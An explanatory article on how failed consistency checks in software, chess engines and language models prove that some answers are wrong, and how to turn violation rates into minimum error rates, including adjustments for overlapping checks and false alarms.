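# What Inconsistent Answers Reveal About Error Rates and About Which Answer Is Wrong

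## What a failed consistency check shows

A consistency check tests a system's answers against one another instead of against an answer key. The tester asks the system two or more questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. If they are not, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing any of the correct answers. Engineers run such checks on ordinary software, and researchers run them on chess engines and on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

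Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup, a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, the opening round. A team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so winning cannot be more likely than getting through. At least one of the two figures is therefore wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this pair of questions to introduce a general form for such checks. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be questions and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their correct answers, which the tester doesn't need to know. The check relies on a rule that if the questions satisfy a relation $P$, then the correct answers satisfy a relation $Q$. In the Argentina case, $P$ holds because one event cannot happen without the other, and $Q$ is that the former is no more probable than the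 latter. The tester picks questions for which $P$ holds, collects the system's answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, and checks whether they satisfy $Q$.

A failed check guarantees that at least one answer is incorrect, because $Q$ would hold if every answer were correct. In that case, the system's answers would be $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $Q$ would hold of them because $P$ holds of the questions. This argument assumes that each question has a correct answer, that the questions stand in relation $P$, and that the rule from $P$ to $Q$ has no exceptions. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, accepting that they will find fewer mistakes in return for every violation being a real mistake.

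The *ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it yet. An *error* is an answer that differs from the ground truth. A *violation* is a set of answers that breaks the rule of a consistency check. The definition of an error is harder to apply to probabilities, because an event either happens or does not, and a forecast of 50% matches neither outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires each rule to hold for every possible set of outcomes and also for any correct forecast, meaning one from a model of the world that accounts accurately for chance. If a set of probabilities breaks such a rule, at least one of them differs from the probability that such a model would give.

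Most of the checks in this field belong to one of five kinds.

| Kind of check | What the correct answers must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to one | Will women hold over half of the US Senate in 2035? Will they hold half or less? |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question have the same answer | Two phrasings of whether the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports will drop below 50% by 2035 |
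| Implication | An event is no more probable than anything it requires | Argentina wins the World Cup; Argentina survives the group stage |
| Symmetry | A change that leaves the problem the same leaves the answer the same | A chess position, and the same position with White's and Black's set-ups exchanged |
| Repeated sampling | One question has one answer, however often the tester asks it | The identical forecasting question, four times over |

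Negation failures are the easiest to spot. Paleka and colleagues give the case of a forecaster who puts 0.5 on Donald Trump being elected US president and 0.7 on someone else being elected. Implications like the one in the Argentina example can also be chained into a rule about trends. The men's 100-metre world record can only get faster, so a forecast for 2032 that is slower than the forecast for 2028 breaks that rule. Repeated sampling makes sense only for systems with some randomness. Language models usually have some, so they can give two different answers to the same question. Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times to test whether randomness alone explained the disagreements between paraphrases, and it accounted for less than a fifth of the large ones.

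More elaborate rules involve more answers. One check that Fluri and colleagues ran is based on Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other. The check uses four forecasts, and a failure means that between one and four of them are wrong.

### The origin in software testing

Software engineers had the same difficulty long before language models. Testing a program normally requires a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. To test such programs, *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed deriving new test cases from earlier ones and comparing the outputs.

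One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, $x$ and $y$, in a network whose links run both ways. If the program returns a path of length $p$, a tester can confirm that every link on the path exists, but in a large network cannot feasibly confirm that there is no shorter path. The tester can, however, run the program again from $y$ to $x$, where the shortest distance must also be $p$. For any stop $v$ along the path, the distances from $x$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $y$ must also add up to $p$. Chen and colleagues show a faulty version of the program that lacks one comparison, so it overwrites a recorded distance with the length of a newer route even when the newer route is longer. On their small network, it reports a distance of 34 from one point to another, which would be hard to dispute in a large network, but running it in the opposite direction exposes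 the fault.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes the method in almost the same terms as $P$ and $Q$, with a relation between inputs implying a relation between outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses a slightly wider definition, a single relation over all the inputs and outputs together. In its example, swapping a word for a synonym should not change whether a program labels a text as positive or negative. Fluri and colleagues present their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing. They focus on questions whose answers lie beyond human knowledge, whereas earlier work mostly dealt with answers that were hard to obtain.

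Consistency checks are attractive for testing language models partly because no one has to label the right answers. A tester writes a rule once and can then apply it to any number of automatically generated inputs. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, although some of the failures were false alarms.

A failed check is often enough for a software engineer, but most users of a language model want to know which of two conflicting answers to drop before they act on one. Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, describe the strength of the method as knowing that a program has a bug without being able to tell whether a particular output is correct. Both runs of the shortest-path program execute the same code, so if they contradict each other, an engineer has reason to look for the faulty line whichever run went wrong. A language model has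 no such line, and Terragni points out that the cause may sit among billions of parameters (the numbers that training sets inside the model).

### Systems whose answers people cannot check

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on questions where people cannot supply the right answers. Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a scalable oversight method that aims to find confidently incorrect answers, whereas other approaches have models and people work together to reach correct ones.

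An answer key can be missing for different reasons. In chess, anyone can see who won, but no human can say exactly how a difficult position should be evaluated, which is why Fluri and colleagues used chess engines as their example of a system stronger than the people testing it. The answer to a forecasting question isn't known until later. In law it may never be known. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed another crime on bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail, then asked again after making the records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but no longer refused when the record was worse. A reader can tell that something is wrong in those cases without having a view on whether the suspects deserved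 bail.

That example depends on the judgement that a longer or more serious record should never help a suspect, which few people would contest. But the ground truth in such a case is a correct decision, not a fact that someone could look up, so the check is only as good as the agreement on the requirements a correct decision must meet.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who report violations often move on to conclusions that the violations do not support. These four claims sound alike:

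- Some answer in this set is wrong.
- At least a certain share of this system's answers is wrong.
- This particular answer is wrong.
- This system is less accurate than that one.

A violation by itself proves only that some answer in the set is wrong. Each of the other claims needs something more.

To calculate a minimum share of wrong answers, the tester has to know how the failed checks overlap. If a system fails ten checks and one question appears in all of them, a single wrong answer could explain every failure. If no question appears twice, at least ten answers are wrong. A tester who deliberately searches for failures will find more of them than one who draws questions at random, so a share calculated from that search depends on how the tester searched as much as on the system.

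It is harder still to tell which answer is wrong. In the Argentina case, the 50% may be too high, the 40% may be too low, or both may be off, and any of these would produce the same violation. Most football followers would have suspected both figures, because 50% is very high for one team out of 48 and 40% is low for the defending champions in a group with Algeria, Austria and Jordan. But that suspicion comes from knowledge of football, since the violation itself shows only that at least one of the figures is wrong.

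The tournament did not settle the matter either. Argentina won all three of its group matches and then lost the final to Spain, 1–0 after extra time, according to FIFA's *Spain complete unprecedented global double* (2026). So the event forecast at 40% happened and the event forecast at 50% did not. But one tournament is weak evidence about a probability, because an event correctly forecast at 50% fails to happen half the time.

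If a system answers "yes" to both a yes-or-no question and its exact negation, exactly one of the answers is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. When more than two answers are possible, a contradiction also doesn't show whether one or both answers are wrong. For example, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia under one wording and Melbourne under another is wrong both times.

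The claim about relative accuracy fails for a different reason, because a system can be consistent and useless. If a forecaster answers 50% to every question, the probabilities of any event and its opposite add up to one. Answers to paraphrased and repeated questions agree, and no event gets a higher probability than something it requires. This forecaster satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use, and fails only three that involve adding or multiplying the probabilities of related events. A second forecaster might give 90% to an event that goes on to happen and 25% to its opposite. These add up to 115%, which is inconsistent, but both are much nearer to the outcome than 50% would have been. Data are needed to determine whether more consistent systems tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that they did among the language-model forecasters they tested,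 while Fluri and colleagues report that consistency in chess engines does not necessarily follow the usual measures of performance.

### Why a passed check does not establish truth

The rules behind these checks hold in every possible state of affairs, since otherwise a violation would prove nothing. Any complete description of a possible state of affairs will therefore pass, even if it is false. Someone certain before the World Cup that Jordan would win it could have answered every question about the tournament accordingly: 100% that Jordan survives the group stage, 100% that it reaches the final, 0% that anyone else takes the title. Jordan lost all three of its matches, but these answers would have passed every negation, paraphrase and implication check because a tournament could have gone that way.

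The same thing can happen with the shortest-path program. If its copy of the network lacks one important link, it may report distances that are too long by the same amount in both directions. The distances to and from the intermediate stops will also add up, because all of its answers are correct for the incomplete network it has.

Chen and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in an earlier technique, Manuel Blum's program checkers, small programs that verify another program's output. An output the checker rejects is definitely wrong, but one it accepts may still be wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) similarly say in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that comparing a language model's answers with known correct ones catches more faults than consistency checks do, but requires costly labelling by hand.

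A passed check can still count as evidence if the likely errors would probably have broken the rule. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they reversed the path, expecting a faulty program to go wrong differently in the two directions and produce a mismatch. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how often wrong answers agree with each other, which the passes themselves don't show. Repeated sampling is especially likely to miss errors, because whatever led a model to a wrong answer the first time is still there the second time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for cases in which a language model repeatedly produces the same incorrect answer. It finds that these errors do not become rarer as models grow larger, whereas errors that vary from one sample to the next do.

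## From the share of failed checks to a minimum error rate

When no answer belongs to more than one check, a system has made at least as many errors as it has failed checks.

Suppose a tester runs $n$ checks with $k$ answers each, and the system fails a share $V$ of them. This share is the *violation rate*. The $Vn$ failed checks contain at least $Vn$ wrong answers, and the system gave $kn$ answers in total. Its *error rate*, the share of its answers that differ from the ground truth, is therefore at least

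$$\frac{Vn}{kn}=\frac{V}{k}.$$

Suppose a tester asks a system 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the negation of each, and the system gives the same answer to both in 180 pairs. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 180 of the 2,000 answers, or 9%, are wrong. If 18% of checks with four answers each failed, the minimum error rate would be only 4.5%, because one wrong answer in four can be enough to fail a check.

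The 9% minimum is certain for the 2,000 answers the tester collected, but the tester usually wants to know about the larger population of questions they were sampled from. If the tester drew the 1,000 checks at random, the standard error of the violation rate is $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82 / 1000}$, or 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.6% to 20.4%. Half of the lower limit is 7.8%, so the minimum error rate for the population is about 8%.

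This calculation treats the pair as the unit of sampling, since each pair either fails or passes as a whole. If the tester wrote ten pairs about each of 100 news stories, the pairs about one story would probably tend to fail together, and the story would be the proper unit. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. If the standard error here were three times as large, the lower limit on the violation rate would drop to about 11% and the minimum error rate to about 5%.

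### What the minimum leaves out

For a yes-or-no question and its negation, the relation between violations and errors is exact. Giving the same answer twice always means exactly one error, while opposite answers are either both right or both wrong. Let $B$ be the share of pairs in which both are wrong. Each violation contributes one error and each pair in $B$ contributes two, out of two answers per pair, so

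$$\text{error rate}=\frac{V+2B}{2}=\frac{V}{2}+B.$$

The tester observes $V$ but not $B$. In the example, 820 pairs passed, and the tester can't tell from the answers how many of those pairs contain two wrong answers. If none do, the error rate is 9%. If 50 do, it is 14%. If all 820 do, it is 91%, which is the maximum because each of the 180 violations contains one correct answer. The wrong answers in $B$ are *hidden errors*, meaning wrong answers that break none of the checks applied to them.

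With more than two possible answers, some conflicting pairs contain two errors. $V/2$ is still a minimum, but $V/2 + B$ is no longer the exact error rate if $B$ counts only the pairs that passed.

The minimum also applies to the questions and negations combined. A system that handles the word "not" badly might answer all 1,000 original questions correctly and get 180 of the negations wrong. Its error rate would be zero on the questions, 18% on the negations and 9% overall. The 180 violations show only that the two error rates add up to at least 18%, so they may be uninformative for someone who will use the system only for questions without negations. To draw a conclusion about either rate separately, the tester needs a reason to think that the system is equally accurate on both wordings.

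### Two answers to the same question

The tester has that reason when asking one question twice under the same conditions, because both answers then come from the same source and have the same chance of being wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the error rate of language models that write programs.

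They ask a model for a program twice, using the same description of the task, and run both programs on the same randomly chosen input. The *incoherence* $I$ is the probability that the two outputs differ. The error $E$ is the probability that the output of one such program differs from the correct output. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

$$I \le 2E.$$

The proof, which appears in full in an earlier version, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), takes three steps. Call the outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the correct output $y$. If $a_1 \neq a_2$, then $a_1 \neq y$ or $a_2 \neq y$, because two different outputs can't both equal $y$. The probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

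$$P(a_1 \neq a_2) \le P(a_1 \neq y) + P(a_2 \neq y).$$

The left side is $I$. Both terms on the right equal $E$, because the model produced both programs in the same way. So an incoherence of 18% implies an error rate of at least 9%, as it did with the negations. Here, though, the 9% applies to any single program the model writes for that task.

The theorem assumes that each input has one correct output. If the task description is ambiguous, two programs can differ without either being faulty. The same proof works for whole programs if "differ" means giving different outputs on at least one possible input. That version is harder to apply, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input.

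The theorem doesn't need the two programs to be independent of each other. If they are, the bound can be improved. Suppose that on some input the possible outputs have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and that the correct one has probability $1-E$. Two independent programs agree with probability $p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \cdots$, and this sum includes the term $(1-E)^2$ for the cases in which both are right. Hence

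$$1-I \ge (1-E)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \ge 1-\sqrt{1-I}.$$

The result also holds for averages over many inputs or questions, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. This bound is only slightly higher than the first when disagreement is rare, but much higher when it is common. An incoherence of 18% gives a minimum error rate of 9.4% instead of 9%, while an incoherence of 90% gives 68% instead of 45%. The first bound counts only one error per disagreement, which is too few when errors are common, because two independent answers will then often both be wrong in different ways.

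Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney half the time, Melbourne 30% of the time and Canberra 20% of the time. Two answers agree with probability $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$, so the incoherence is 62%. The first bound gives a minimum error rate of 31% and the second gives 38%. The true error rate is 80%.

Measuring incoherence takes more sampling than these formulas suggest. By Valentin and colleagues' formula, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 comparisons, each with two newly generated programs and a new input. Because generating programs is the most resource-intensive step, their experiments use only ten programs per task and compare a randomly chosen pair on each of 1,000 inputs. These comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same ten programs. In a tenth of them, the random choice picks the same program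 twice, so they never show a disagreement. On average, the measured incoherence is therefore nine-tenths of the true figure, which makes the resulting minimum error rate slightly lower than it could be.

They also give the number of comparisons needed to show that incoherence is low. If 299 independent comparisons show no disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that incoherence is at most 1%. However, the inequality does not turn this into an upper limit on the error rate, because a model that writes the same faulty program every time has an incoherence of zero.

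### Answers that belong to several checks

So far, each answer has belonged to one check. In practice, testers often reuse answers across checks so that they can add rules without asking more questions. This changes how to calculate the minimum error rate from the share of failed checks.

Suppose a system predicts no rain in a town in April, but also predicts rain there on each of the first ten days of the month. Rain on any of those days means rain in April, so the tester can check the monthly answer against each daily one. All ten checks fail. With $V = 1$ and $k = 2$, the formula $V/k$ would put the error rate at 50% or more. But the system gave only eleven answers, and if only the monthly one is wrong, the error rate is 1/11, or about 9%.

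A safe minimum for the number of errors is the size of the smallest set of answers that includes at least one from every failed check. Every failed check contains at least one wrong answer, so the wrong answers form such a set. There must therefore be at least as many errors as answers in the smallest such set. In the April case, the monthly answer appears in all ten failed checks, so only one error is guaranteed.

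Finding the smallest set can take impractically long for a large collection of answers. Two simpler counts are also safe:

- The tester can pick out failed checks that have no answers in common. Each needs its own wrong answer, so their number is a minimum for the number of errors.
- If no answer appears in more than $r$ checks, one wrong answer can explain at most $r$ failures, so the tester can divide the number of failures by $r$.

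Both counts give one error in the April case. They can fall short of the smallest touching set elsewhere, but they never exceed it.

Even the size of the smallest touching set can underestimate the number of errors. Suppose a tester words a question in four ways, gets the answers yes, yes, no, no, and compares each answer only with the next. The only violation is between the second and third answers, so the smallest touching set contains one answer. But all four wordings have the same correct answer, so two of the responses are wrong whether that answer is yes or no. Changing only the second answer to no would remove the violation but create another between the first and second answers.

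The stronger method is to find a *minimal repair*, the smallest set of answers that would have to change to make the whole collection consistent. The correct answers satisfy all the rules, so correcting every wrong answer would also make the collection consistent. The number of wrong answers is therefore at least the size of the minimal repair. Here the minimal repair has two answers, so at least half of the four answers are wrong.

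No larger minimum follows from the rules alone, because the nearest consistent set of answers might be the truth. The *error floor*, the smallest error rate compatible with the observed violations, is therefore the number of answers changed in a minimal repair divided by the total number of answers. For separate pairs of yes-or-no answers, it equals $V/2$. The answers changed in a minimal repair may not be the wrong ones, and a collection often has more than one minimal repair. In the example, changing the first two answers works as well as changing the last two, so repair algorithms need further information to choose between such repairs.

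In the special case of repeated sampling, the tester asks one question many times, and the way to make the answers consistent with the fewest changes is to change them all to the most common one. If ten answers about the capital of Australia are split five for Sydney, three for Melbourne and two for Canberra, at least five must change. The minimum error rate is therefore 50%, which is well above the 31% and 38% calculated from the disagreement rate but below the actual error rate of 80%.

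### Numerical answers

Two yes-or-no answers either agree or conflict, but two numerical answers can be inconsistent by any amount. Suppose two numerical answers should be equal but differ by $d$. Wherever their shared correct value $y$ lies, its distances to the two answers add up to at least $d$. The average of the two errors is therefore at least $d/2$, so at least one answer is off by $d/2$ or more.

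Chess engines, the programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, commonly express an advantage in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, which the engine Stockfish evaluated at 0.66. When the researchers swapped the colours and turned the board, so that Black had White's old position, the evaluation should have become −0.66 but was −2.17. The gap is 1.51 pawns, so at least one of the evaluations was off by about three-quarters of a pawn or more.

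To count errors among numerical answers, the tester has to choose a threshold $t$ and call an answer wrong when it is off by more than $t$. If two answers should be equal, a gap of more than $2t$ guarantees that at least one of them is wrong, but a smaller gap does not. The earlier bounds therefore apply if the tester counts only gaps above $2t$ as violations. If the correct answers may differ by up to $s$, a gap of $d$ guarantees that at least one answer is off by at least $(d-s)/2$, rather than $d/2$.

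Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six language models this way. They took 500 chess positions without pawns and rotated the board by 180°, which doesn't change a position's value if neither side can castle. Some of the original positions did allow castling, so they kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 0.8 of a pawn of each other. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025 run without its reasoning mode, gave pairs of ordinary scores that differed by more than three pawns in 352 cases. If the true values are within 0.8 of a pawn, at least one score in each of those pairs is off by more than 1.1 pawns, so at least 352 of the model's 1,000 evaluations, or 35%, were that far off.

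Their results also show that missing answers can lower the minimum error rate. DeepSeek Chat gave ordinary scores to both positions in only 32 of its 500 pairs, and in 24 of those the scores were more than three pawns apart. By the same reasoning, we can prove only 2.4% of its 1,000 responses wrong. Yet it was no more consistent than GPT-5.1, since just eight of its pairs came within three pawns. In most of the others, it gave at least one score extreme enough to represent a forced checkmate, or it declined to evaluate at least one position. Leaving such pairs out of the error count keeps the minimum valid, but a low minimum may then mean only that the system gave few comparable answers.

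### The Leela Chess Zero experiment

In their largest experiment, Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela evaluates a position for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win). It computes this evaluation by exploring possible continuations, and the user can set how many positions, called search nodes, it explores. The main experiment used 400 nodes, which is enough for superhuman play.

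Three of the checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games:

- In a *forced move*, the player has only one legal move, so the evaluation before the move and after it should match.
- For a *recommended move*, the same should hold when the player makes the move Leela considers best.
- In *position mirroring*, White and Black exchange set-ups, which leaves the situation of the player to move the same.

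The fourth check, *board transformations*, needs positions without pawns or castling, since the direction of the board matters to both. These are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones by giving each side the same four randomly chosen non-pawn pieces. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table gives the share of checks in which this difference exceeded each threshold.

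| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

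Leela is usually consistent, but in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180, two evaluations that should be equal differ by more than 0.5. In each of these positions, at least one evaluation is off by more than 0.25, a quarter of the distance between a draw and a win. This is true whatever the correct evaluation is, as long as it is the same for both orientations of the board.

The rows are harder to compare than they look. A board transformation check involves up to eight evaluations, and the other checks involve two. At a gap of 0.25, board transformations fail about three times as often as recommended moves. Dividing by the number of evaluations gives 0.6%/8, or 0.075%, for board transformations and 0.2%/2, or 0.1%, for recommended moves. So the check with fewer failures proves slightly more error per evaluation. (The error in question is a deviation of more than 0.125, half the gap.)

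The recommended-move check is valid even when the move is a blunder that changes a player's prospects. Leela's evaluation of a position is its estimate of the result after the move it recommends, so the figures before and after that move are estimates of the same thing. Fluri and colleagues show one such case from a master-level game, in which Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook. After the move, Leela's estimate was 0%, because the move had given White an opportunity for checkmate. Small differences are normal, since uncertainty falls as a game goes on, and the researchers do not count them as failures.

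More search made Leela more consistent, though slowly. The researchers repeated the recommended-move check at seven settings, of which four appear here.

| Search nodes | Gap > 0.05 | Gap > 0.1 | Gap > 0.25 | Gap > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

With one node, Leela does not look ahead. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes multiplies the work by eight and makes failures between 3 and 6.6 times rarer. The decline is almost a straight line on a log-log graph, so each doubling of the search removes a roughly constant share of the remaining failures. Between 400 and 3,200 nodes, that share is about 30% for gaps above 0.05 and a little under half for gaps above 0.25.

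Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by chess experts. To make the engines comparable, they adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about evenly against Leela over at least 1,000 games. This took about 81,000 nodes for the neural network version and 4.1 million for the rule-based version.

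The engines are equally strong, but which one failed more often depended on the check. In position mirroring, gaps exceeded 0.05 in 25% of pairs for Stockfish's neural-network version, 16.4% for its rule-based version and 0.4% for Leela. In board transformations, the figures were 7.5%, 3.7% and 20.2%. The sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as a win is likely enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. Still, a minimum error rate from any one of these checks depends on the check as well as on the engine.

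### Failures found by a deliberate search

Large gaps are so rare in random positions that Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions and compares Leela's evaluations of each position and its 180° rotation. It keeps the positions with large differences, combines them by swapping pieces between boards, and makes small random changes, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. After up to 20 rounds it starts again with new positions, until it has analysed 50,000 in total.

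The researchers compared three runs of this search with a random search of the same size, using a stronger setting of 1,600 nodes.

| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
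| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

They report that the genetic search found up to nine times as many failures, which matches the first run at gaps above 0.75. The second run did even better and found a gap above 1, larger than any in the random search. But for gaps above 0.05, the genetic search found fewer failures than the random one. It was set up to find large gaps, and it covered only one of the seven transformations.

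Each of these failures proves that Leela made an error. A gap above 0.5 means that at least one evaluation is off by more than 0.25, no matter how the tester found the position. But the percentages in the genetic rows are not violation rates for any population of chess positions, because the algorithm selected positions Leela had failed on and then produced more like them.

Many of the failures also descend from the same few boards, so they may all reflect one weakness. One of the algorithm's random changes rotates a board by 180°, which produces the same pair of positions in the opposite order, so a count of failed boards could include that pair twice.

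The random search gives a rate only for the kind of position it drew, which was artificial, with no pawns and equal pieces on both sides. That rate is a poor guide to how often Leela misjudges positions in real games. The choice of positions had a large effect on Stockfish too. Martin and colleagues reproduced an earlier study's inconsistencies under its original conditions, which included randomly generated positions and a search only ten half-moves deep. Stockfish was much more consistent with positions from real games and deeper searches. Martin and colleagues conclude that changing the settings or the set of positions can drastically alter how many faults such tests find.

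A tester can deliberately look for failures and still estimate the failure rate if they know how likely each position was to be selected. If positions of one type are ten times as likely to appear in the sample as in play, each failure among them should count a tenth as much. The tester can't correct the genetic algorithm's results this way, because nobody knows how likely it was to reach any particular position.

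## Violations that are not errors

The minimum error rates calculated so far depend on the assumption that every recorded violation contains at least one wrong answer, but a tester can record a violation when all the answers are correct. Suppose a tester asks whether a bridge will open by 30 June, then asks whether it will open after 30 June, treating the second question as the negation of the first. A system that answers "no" to both seems to contradict itself, but both answers are right if the bridge never opens.

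A recorded violation that involves no error is a *false alarm*. If enough recorded violations are false alarms, the calculated minimum error rate can exceed the true one.

### How false alarms arise

The bridge example fails because the two questions are not exact opposites. Language models write many of the questions for these checks, and Paleka and colleagues had to screen their generated pairs for this fault. Even their illustration of a violation uses questions that are not exact opposites. In it, a forecaster gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. That total is too high because the parties can't both win, but a total of 90% could be correct because someone else might win.

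A paraphrase can also change the question. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must decide whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels". It does, but not if a tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. The model correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown", but a check that treats the two premises as equivalent would record a violation. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a rule that a spelling mistake should not change the answer produced a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which is hardly recognisable as "capital".

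Some questions have more than one right answer. In the same study, models had to name the relation between two people in a text. For Charles I and Charles II, both "son" and "successor" are correct, but the automatic comparison treated them as conflicting.

The rule may have exceptions. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that a language model wrote for software that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The test relied on the rule that adding spaces at the end of a file never changes its content. This is usually true, but in certain blocks of text the spaces become part of the content. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repair the test, false alarms of this kind stopped, but others remained.

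Finally, a language model that compares two texts may see a contradiction where there is none. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, found that their detector treated the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English equivalent, "Dreams 1", as conflicting names. It also confused people who share a name and compared facts from different periods. Some cases need expert knowledge, such as the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl. One Wikipedia article gives it as Al2BeO4 and another as BeAl2O4, and both are valid.

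### Correcting the minimum with an audit

A tester can correct for false alarms by examining a random sample of the recorded violations by hand. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answers, only whether all the answers in a violation could be correct together. If a share $r$ of the violations is real, the minimum error rate falls from $V/k$ to

$$\frac{rV}{k}.$$

If 18% of pairs fail and 85% of those failures contain a real error, the minimum error rate is $0.85 \times 0.18 / 2$, or 7.65%, instead of 9%.

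Both $r$ and $V$ usually come from samples, so both add uncertainty. If the tester draws $n$ checks at random and audits $m$ randomly chosen violations, the standard error of $rV$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{V^2\,r(1-r)}{m}+\frac{r^2\,V(1-V)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of $rV$, the share of pairs with real failures, reflects uncertainty from both the audit and the choice of checks. Suppose 180 of 1,000 pairs fail, and an auditor examines 100 of the 180 and finds that 85 are real failures. Then $rV$ is 15.3%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 12.9% to 17.7%. Half of the lower limit, about 6.5%, is the minimum error rate for the larger population of questions.

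Auditing the other 80 violations would hardly raise that minimum, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 1,000 pairs. A much smaller audit would lower it. If the auditor examined 20 violations and found 17 real, the minimum would be about 5.9%, although the formula is rough for so few cases.

When a tester uses several rules, $r$ has to weight each rule by the number of violations it produces. Suppose one rule produces 900 violations, of which 40% are real, and another produces 100, of which 90% are real. An audit that samples the same number of violations from each rule would give 65%, but only 45% of the 1,000 violations are real.

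The audit can contain mistakes too. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people reviewed machine-written paraphrases and disagreed about some of them. A cautious tester can count only the violations that every auditor agrees are real.

### Violations that the tester misses

The opposite mistake, failing to record a real violation, makes the minimum lower than it could be, but the minimum remains true because the violations the tester did find still contain wrong answers.

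Testers sometimes accept such misses to get fewer false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a program scored how similar two answers were in meaning, and the researchers set cut-off scores for counting answers as different. They chose cut-offs that caught 75% of the real violations in a preliminary sample and missed the rest.

A tester can recover some of the loss by auditing checks that passed. If a share $q$ of those contains a real violation, the minimum rises to $(rV + q(1-V))/k$. In the example with 18% and 85%, finding real violations in 2% of the passed pairs would raise the minimum from 7.65% to about 8.5%. The tester may need to read many passed pairs to estimate such a small share.

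### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues ran this kind of audit on the English Wikipedia. They drew 700 facts at random from the version of 1 November 2024, each a short statement of one piece of information. Their system, CLAIRE, used a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed the contradictions for 23 of them, so $r$ was 52%.

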